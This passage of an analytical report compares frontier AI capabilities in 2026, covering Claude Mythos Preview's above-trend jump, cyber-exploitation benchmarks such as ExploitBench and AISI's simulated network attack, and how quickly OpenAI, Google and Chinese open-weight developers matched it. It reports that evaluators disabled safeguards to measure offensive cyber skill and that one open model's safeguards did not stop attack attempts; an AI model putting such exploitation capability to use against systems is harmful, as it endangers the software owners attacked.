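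Claude Mythos Preview also made a large gain on another research test, though gains of that size were not new for Anthropic. The model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is how many times faster the training becomes. In June, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different processors, so it repeated them all on the same kind.

| Model | Speed-up first published | Speed-up on fixed hardware |
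|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |

On the corrected figures, Mythos Preview doubled the score of Opus 4.6, but only ten weeks earlier Opus 4.6 had nearly doubled the score of Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 also came much closer to Mythos Preview here than on the AECI.

### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

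The case for an exceptional jump is strongest in cyberattacks, and the model's skill at them is why Anthropic restricted its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding weaknesses in software, and exploiting a known weakness to make the software do something its owner has forbidden.

To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the ECI's method. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, was about three months ahead.

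The index also helps explain why some people saw no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, so the stronger April version could score only slightly higher on them. It scored clearly higher on newer, harder tests.

Epoch made some judgement calls in building this index. For example, one benchmark's creators thought that only 60% to 70% of its tasks were possible, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. It found that the result hardly changed with any ceiling of 50% or more. Of the four tests behind much of the gain, one comes from Anthropic and three, including AISI's networks, come from outside the company.

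The evidence on finding weaknesses is much less clear. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. The increase coincided with the release, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic had offered partner organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same budget.

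Some evidence suggests that they would have. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Partners such as Mozilla were more impressed, but they received free credits, so Epoch does not treat them as neutral.

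A fair test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes closest, though it mixes finding weaknesses with exploiting them. Mythos Preview caused a crash, the lowest level of success, in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later and generally weaker model. That is a real improvement on an already strong skill. Epoch thinks the practical gain may come more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses are serious, both of which save people time.

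Marcus's view therefore does not apply to exploitation. Even at the low end of Epoch's interval, Mythos Preview was three months ahead of a trend that includes other developers' models. It could be unremarkable on the industry's general trend and still be exceptional at exploitation.

### What caused the jump

Anthropic credits human researchers for the jump. It says it interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and that they had little help from the AI models available at the time. It gave outside reviewers some details but published none, so others cannot check this account.

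The main alternative Anthropic wanted to rule out was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In an informal poll of 130 volunteers, its staff did report being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI, on average (geometric mean). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that METR suspects these answers were too high.

Faster staff also do not make research proportionally faster, because experiments still need computing power. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a higher estimate, that a fourfold gain would speed up research about 1.75 times. These gains came from Mythos Preview itself, so they could not have helped much to build it. Even if the pace had doubled, it would have taken five months to produce five months of extra progress.

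Mythos Preview's larger size is another likely cause of the jump. Leaked information placed it in a new tier of models larger than Opus. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that Opus 4.7's position on the earlier trend line supports this explanation, because a better method that worked at every size should have raised Opus 4.7 too. He also suspected that Anthropic waited longer than usual before evaluating Mythos Preview. If so, its true lead over the trend was greater than the release date implies.

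Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, which may have been too soon to carry a new method over to it. Opus 4.8 is a better test because it came out on 28 May, more than seven weeks after Mythos Preview. It was still on the old line, and Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

In July, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 in the model's card, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 at 161.3, and noted that it was the first Opus model above the old trend. If Opus 5 is smaller than the Mythos models, their size was not essential to reaching that level, though it may have helped Anthropic reach it more than three months sooner. Anthropic could have adapted its research to smaller models in the meantime, or trained Opus 5 partly on a Mythos model's outputs. But Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, and Opus 5 may be larger than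 earlier Opus models.

A larger model would normally also use more compute in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total computing supply that it had used about 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos Preview, roughly fifteen times Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* objects that 10²⁷ is about what the long-run trend in training compute predicted. More compute would explain a surplus only if Anthropic's earlier models had been below that trend, which nobody outside the company can confirm.

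These explanations can all be partly true. GPT-4.5 was very large for its time and still trailed o1, so size alone does not guarantee a lead. Most plausibly, Anthropic trained a larger model with more compute, and new research helped it benefit from the extra scale. The results of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 make it less likely that the jump came only from a general improvement in method, but they do not show how much each cause contributed.

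### Later models and the new trend

If the jump was a one-off, later models should follow a higher trend line with the old slope. If it began a lasting acceleration, they should rise further and further above the old line. If Anthropic merely brought forward progress that would have come anyway, they should fall back to the old line.

The table compares these possibilities with the scores of two later models. All figures are gains in AECI points since Mythos Preview. Anthropic's method produced the two faster slopes in April.

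| Outcome | Mythos 5 (9 June) | Mythos 5.1 (1 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Higher line, old slope of 13.6 a year | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| New slope of 28.8 a year | +5.0 | +11.6 |
| New slope of 67.4 a year | +11.6 | +27.1 |
| Measured gain | +2.4 | +4.9 |

The measured gains are close to what we would expect if the trend line had moved up but kept its old slope. Anthropic refitted the index between June and September, so the September figure is the sum of two gains: Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview, measured in June, and Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, measured in September. The refit lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5, so comparing scores from different cards would have hidden most of the progress.

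Anthropic drew the same conclusion in September, calling the jump "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line up. METR's tests of Mythos 5 provide limited support for this. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it "roughly on-trend", but noted that the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its ability.

The evidence against the steepest slope is strong, since that slope would have put Mythos 5.1 more than 20 points above its actual score. The evidence against a slight acceleration is much weaker, because each score is uncertain by several points in either direction and Anthropic has released few models since April. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because a dramatic acceleration caused by AI would cross one of the danger thresholds in its own safety policy. The internal measures it cites against such an acceleration are mostly secret.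 In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged early signs of a possible acceleration. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small model under a limited budget. It considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, but added that Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for such tasks.

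## How quickly do the other leading American labs match a jump?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead as of June 2026, at 98 days. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, interpreted these shorter leads as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

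That is only partly right, because Epoch tracks which model leads, not which company. On its September scores, eight of the 17 changes in the lead were from one OpenAI model to another. The table shows how long each company led.

| Company in the lead | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mar 2023 to Feb 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Feb to Apr 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Apr to Jun 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Jun to Sep 2024 | 84 |
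| OpenAI | Sep 2024 to Mar 2025 | 200 |
| Google | Mar to Apr 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | Apr to Nov 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Nov to Dec 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | 180 |

OpenAI led for 86% of this period, and its last three leads each lasted six to seven months. Whenever Anthropic or Google took the lead, OpenAI regained it within twelve weeks.

A rival can match a record without taking the lead, if a better model has come out by then. Another American company took a median of 96 days to match each of the 17 record holders from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, about twice the median time a model held the record. The matching time hasn't clearly fallen since GPT-4. The median was 78 days for the six models that took the lead in 2024, and about 100 days for the ten that took it between March 2025 and April 2026.

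Individual matching times can depend on tiny differences in score. In Epoch's data from June 2026, xAI's Grok 4 has the same score as OpenAI's o3, so it matched o3 when it was released in July 2025, 84 days after o3. In the September data, Grok 4 scores 0.15 points lower than o3, so the first match is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 216 days after o3. GPT-4's long lead is uncertain for the same reason. Claude 3 Opus ended it by scoring only 0.3 points higher, and the first models whose 90% intervals were entirely above GPT-4's were OpenAI's own reasoning models, eighteen months after GPT-4.

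### How Google and Anthropic matched o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Google took 131 days to release a reasoning model that matched it on Epoch AI's scores. That model, the January 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 136.2 against o1-preview's 135.8. The Chinese company DeepSeek had passed o1-preview a day earlier with R1. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came 165 days after o1-preview and scored 141.8.

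OpenAI released the full o1, which scored 142.7, on 17 December. Google passed it in late March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose release date differs by six days between Epoch's analyses, so the match took either 98 or 104 days. Anthropic's matching time depends on how close a score has to be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days, and that difference in score is well inside the uncertainty. The first Anthropic model with a higher score was Claude Opus 4, after 156 days.

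Rivals also came close to o1-preview within three months without using reasoning models. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, was 1.5 points below it, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in December, was 0.6 below, though Gemini's score is very uncertain. Rivals needed reasoning models to match the full o1.

Four or five months was long enough for Google and Anthropic to learn from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. They may also have already had similar projects under way, and the dates fit both explanations.

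### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later. The two were probably close in general ability. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, compared with a rough estimate of 160 for Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview stood out most in cyberattacks, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only partly matched it. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 completed every step in 3 of 10 runs. That was as many as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but half as many as the newer one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists both models among those with the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen.

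The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared both models in more detail in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI switched off the developers' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. The table gives the scores in per cent, with standard errors.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
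| ExploitBench | Build an attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve capture-the-flag security puzzles | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
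| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Both models also scored at least 95% on three sets of mathematics problems, which were too easy to separate them.

Only two of the nine differences are clearly larger than chance would produce, and both favour Mythos Preview. Its 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is about ten times the standard error of the difference, and its 8.6-point lead on SWE-Bench Verified is nearly four times. GPT-5.5's lead on the capture-the-flag puzzles is only 1.3 times the standard error, so the two models may be equally good at them. The near tie on PortBench also makes the SWE-Bench result weaker evidence of a general lead in programming. PortBench is private, whereas developers may have trained on solutions to the public SWE-Bench problems.

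ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it. The model must build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running its own code. The benchmark therefore directly tests exploitation, the skill on which Epoch found Mythos Preview furthest ahead of trend.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July, the day after the date on CAISI's report. The gap in exploit development therefore lasted at least 93 days, unless GPT-5.5 Pro, which CAISI's table leaves out, had already closed it. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI of 161.1 doesn't show whether it closed the gap, because GPT-5.5 Pro already had a slightly higher general score in April. Finding out when OpenAI caught up would require a later OpenAI model's result on ExploitBench or a similar test. On current evidence, OpenAI matched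 Mythos Preview within 16 days on most of what CAISI measured, but apparently took at least three months on exploit development, the skill that mattered most to Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

### What a 16-day match shows

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement of Mythos Preview, because training a frontier model takes months, and the developer then has to test it and prepare to serve it to customers. OpenAI also had little chance to train on Mythos Preview's answers, since Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations. The two companies must have been developing similar capabilities in parallel, although OpenAI could have picked up ideas earlier from published research or from people who changed jobs.

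The exact number of days is much less informative, because the match required only that OpenAI's next model be good enough and that its release happen to fall soon after Anthropic's. OpenAI released five flagship models between 11 December 2025 and 9 July 2026, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, at intervals of 28 to 77 days. A date picked at random from that period has a 30% chance of being at most 16 days before OpenAI's next release.

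The timing may also have been deliberate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and in July xAI, Meta and OpenAI all released major models within two days. With so many releases, some will coincide by chance, but companies also have a reason to answer a rival's announcement quickly. OpenAI could have brought the release of GPT-5.5 forward by a few weeks without developing it any faster. The release dates also don't show which company finished its model first, since either could have held its model back.

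Quoting only the fastest match also introduces a selection effect, because one rival can match a jump quickly while the others remain far behind. Google had not matched Mythos Preview by the end of July, almost four months after the announcement. Google's best model on Epoch's index was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 154.6.

### Do developers catch up where they are weakest?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) looks at many more releases. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the analysis covers eight categories of request, including programming, mathematics and creative writing. On a standard rating scale of this kind, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

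They start with a model of competition as a game. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, and its payoff is

payoff = average chance of beating a rival − cost of investment

If developers face diminishing returns, the same investment improves a weak capability more than a strong one. Competition also gives a developer a reason to fix its weaknesses. Raman and colleagues prove that performance gaps shrink to zero if returns diminish and each round of improvement is large enough relative to the remaining gaps. But developers can end up with different strengths if one needs less investment to improve at mathematics and another needs less to improve at writing.

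To look for catch-up in the data, they took 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model. They compared its improvement in each category with how far the old model had trailed the best rival:

improvement = usual gain for that developer and category + usual gain for that category and quarter + β × gap

The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. So if a developer trailed by 10 more points in a category, its next model improved by about 4.8 points more in that category.

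Some of that could be measurement error. If the old model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and so does the improvement when the next model is rated accurately. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split one set of votes at random and calculated two ratings for the same models. Noise alone produced a slope of about 0.10, much too small to explain the result. However, these votes covered only a few months of 2025 and three of the eight categories.

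Another of their tests makes the finding less relevant to how labs respond to a jump. When they separated the old model's weakness from the rival's strength, the rival's strength did not predict how good the new model would be (estimate −0.08, standard error 0.12). Developers improved most where their own models were poor. A model that is unusually weak by its developer's own standards may tend to have a better successor, whatever rivals do.

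This fits parallel development better than a race in which each jump provokes a response. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that explanation, and Raman and colleagues say they can't identify what causes the catch-up or show that leaderboards cause convergence. Votes measure which answers people prefer, which may be a poor measure of a skill such as exploit development.

The gaps on LM Arena narrowed overall between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Adding models to the list would narrow these gaps somewhat by itself, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. Developers still kept some of their strengths. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were relatively good at following instructions and handling long requests, while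 Google's and Meta's did relatively well in creative writing and long conversations. Two models can perform equally well overall and still differ on the task a user cares about, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did.

### The race in the second half of 2026

By the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had built a clear lead over the other American developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the ECI with 162.5 in June, and in July Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of it. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta at the end of July scored between 153.9 and 154.6. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, so all three companies had a calendar lag of more than seven months. xAI's lag had grown from less than three months when it released Grok 4 a year earlier.

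The autumn releases came close together. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and gave organisations it had vetted access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

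Anthropic's own results put Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra in programming. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, and Astra 65.5%. Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3% and Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, 62.3%. On this test, Anthropic overtook Astra 67 days after Astra's rollout began. The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports a similar lead on FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, but cautions that the results depend on settings and test conditions. Anthropic also chose which results to publish, so they are weaker evidence of a general lead than an independent index would be.

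The 67 days may overstate how long Anthropic took. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a report on a Macedonian news site, says selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 for some time before the launch. The advance was less clear in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more known vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but Mediasat notes that Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, on the company's other evaluations.

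## How quickly have Chinese and open-weight models matched particular American releases?

Since late 2024, Chinese open-weight models have matched particular American releases after about four to nine months. Matching GPT-4 took much longer. The dated pairs of models below come from AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares open and closed models in three periods, using different tests for each because benchmarks saturate.

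| American release | Matching model | Tested by | Tests | Matching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) at the earliest, DeepSeek V3 (Dec 2024) at the latest | Cloutier and colleagues | Early language tests | 16 to 21 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (Dec 2024) | Cloutier and colleagues | Early language tests | about 7 months |
| o1-preview (Sep 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (Jan 2025) | Epoch AI | ECI | 4.3 months |
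| o1-preview (Sep 2024) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | Cloutier and colleagues | Reasoning tests | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (Apr 2026) | Cloutier and colleagues | Agentic tests | 4.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | AISI | 70 cyber tasks | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | AISI | Simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
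| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | Cloutier and colleagues; CAISI | Agentic tests; CAISI's overall scale | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | AISI; CAISI | 70 cyber tasks; CAISI's cyber scale | 4.3 months |

Moonshot develops the Kimi models, and Z.ai develops the GLM models. Each testing group evaluated only some of the available models, so another model may have matched an American release sooner than the table shows.

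### Three eras of tests

Cloutier and colleagues distinguish an early era (2022 to 2024), a reasoning era (2024 to 2025) and an agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Within each era, they set the best result to 100, score the other models relative to it and give every test equal weight.

Open models started far behind. On school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. No open model tested passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024, so none of them can have matched the stronger GPT-4 before then. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 that December, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. OpenAI had designed GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, so V3 had probably matched GPT-4 too. These dates give the table's range of 16 to 21 months for matching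 GPT-4.

The two entries for o1-preview differ because they use different tests. DeepSeek's R1 was already ahead on Epoch's index, but on SemiAnalysis's reasoning tests it began 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and only its May update, R1-0528, closed the gap. CAISI later tested both versions of R1, and its results show that the first was uneven. The update raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, only from 87.5% to 89.0%, but raised it from 58.3% to 73.3% on competition mathematics and from 25.4% to 44.6% on SWE-Bench Verified. How soon R1 "matched" o1-preview therefore depends on how much weight the tests give to knowledge.

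In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves with each era. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the result depends heavily on which models they start from. They count the 8.5 months from the release of o1-preview. If we count from the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, R1-0528 came after 5.3 months, only half a month longer than Kimi K2.6 took in the next era.

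The choice of Opus 4.5 also affects the result. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as the start of the agentic era because users found it reliable, but GPT-5.2, released only 17 days later, did better on the paper's own tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The pairs show that matching became much faster after GPT-4, but they are much weaker evidence that it has kept getting faster since.

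### AISI's study of cyber capability

For cybersecurity, AISI has better evidence that the gap narrowed, because it compared models over time on a fixed set of tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity when it was released.

The fixed set has 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

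GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level has so few tasks that, with one attempt at each, one more success would add 12.5 percentage points. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and paired the open models with the same closed ones.

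V4-Pro's result is more ambiguous. AISI considers it comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark placed it lower, somewhere between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November (Clark, 2026). If "matching" means scoring at least as high, then by Clark's placement V4-Pro matched GPT-5 rather than Opus 4.5, and the match took about eight months instead of five.

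In AISI's second test, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability even at release. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro was further behind than that on the network.

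AISI gives the network less weight because it has few tests of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The drop to a lag of four to seven months is a sign of faster matching, but it rests on two models in 2026 and on earlier results that AISI has not published in detail. AISI probably also underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

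The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. Extra attempts could make up for some unreliability, but only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

All the closed models in these matches came out before April 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the later jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A rival that took four months to match an ordinary advance may take longer to match an unusually large one.

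### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 across a wider range of subjects and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. Overall, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. Like Epoch, CAISI estimates one ability score per model from many benchmarks. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task.

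Z.ai had claimed a much quicker match. It placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released in April, and Opus 4.8, released in May. By that ranking, Z.ai had matched Opus 4.7 within two months. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

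GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public test than on a private one. It scored 75.3% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, 5.7 points below GPT-5.5, and 41.7% on the private PortBench, 36.3 points below. Training on public problems would explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because Anthropic's Opus 4.8 shows a smaller shift in the same direction, from 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified to 17 points behind on PortBench.

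GLM-5.2 also came close to the American models on science questions and scored above 95% on all three sets of mathematics problems. CAISI used instructions supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without those instructions.

Chinese models have been stronger in these subjects than in long practical tasks for some time. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released five and a half months after Claude Opus 4. The Kimi model scored 84.3% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4, but Opus 4 led by 66.7% to 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. A single matching time for the two models would hide this difference between subjects.

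### Has any of them matched Mythos Preview?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it within a week (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated network. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the attack, in April.

The table applies different standards for a match. It uses CAISI's July scores for Mythos Preview and the best result AISI or CAISI had measured for a Chinese or open-weight model by the end of July.

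| Bar | Mythos Preview | Best Chinese or open-weight result | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.9% | GLM-5.2, 91.4% | Yes, within the margin of error, after 70 days |
| Finish the simulated network at least once in ten runs | 3 and 6 of 10 (two checkpoints) | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | Yes, after 100 days |
| Finish it as often as the newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | Probably not |
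| Rewrite programs in another language (PortBench) | 80.1% | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 43.8% | No |
| Develop exploits (ExploitBench) | 57.2% | Kimi K3, 32.2% | No |

The science questions are easy for recent models, most of which score around 90%. A single completion of the network is more impressive, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded three times. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than half the time. The newer checkpoint succeeded six times, and if Kimi K3 were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 6% of the time.

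Average progress across all ten runs is more informative than the one complete run. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 16 for Opus 4.6. By that measure, Kimi K3 matched Opus 4.6 after 5.3 months, and the complete run was lucky.

Kimi K3 was furthest behind on exploit development. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, at which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

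The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the 76.2% score overstates how far Kimi K3 was behind Mythos Preview, because the American frontier had moved since April. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's earlier assessment, about 25 points above Kimi K3. The two rounds of testing are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second, but that three-point difference is too small to explain the gap. Kimi K3 also scored below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which scored about 40% in the first round.

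On more general work, Kimi K3 may have matched Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, and Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic rates above Mythos Preview. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because they find Anthropic's products better and partly because developers can train for public benchmarks. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason K3 does better on general work than on hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards would have kept advanced hacking out of any Claude answers that Moonshot trained on.

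The scores also overstate the gap between the models for someone who wants to misuse one. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July, after which anyone could run it without Moonshot's supervision.

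### Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.3

Z.ai came closer to Mythos Preview a month later, at least by its own figures. It launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August with a focus on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the company's results on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger weaknesses in source code. Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are within a point of each other, so they show at most that the three models are about equally good at this task.

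On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%. Even on Z.ai's figures, then, GLM-5.3 was far behind the August frontier. But it was within 3 points of the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. If an independent tester confirmed GLM-5.3's score, a Chinese developer would have taken a little over four months to nearly match Mythos Preview at its most distinctive skill.

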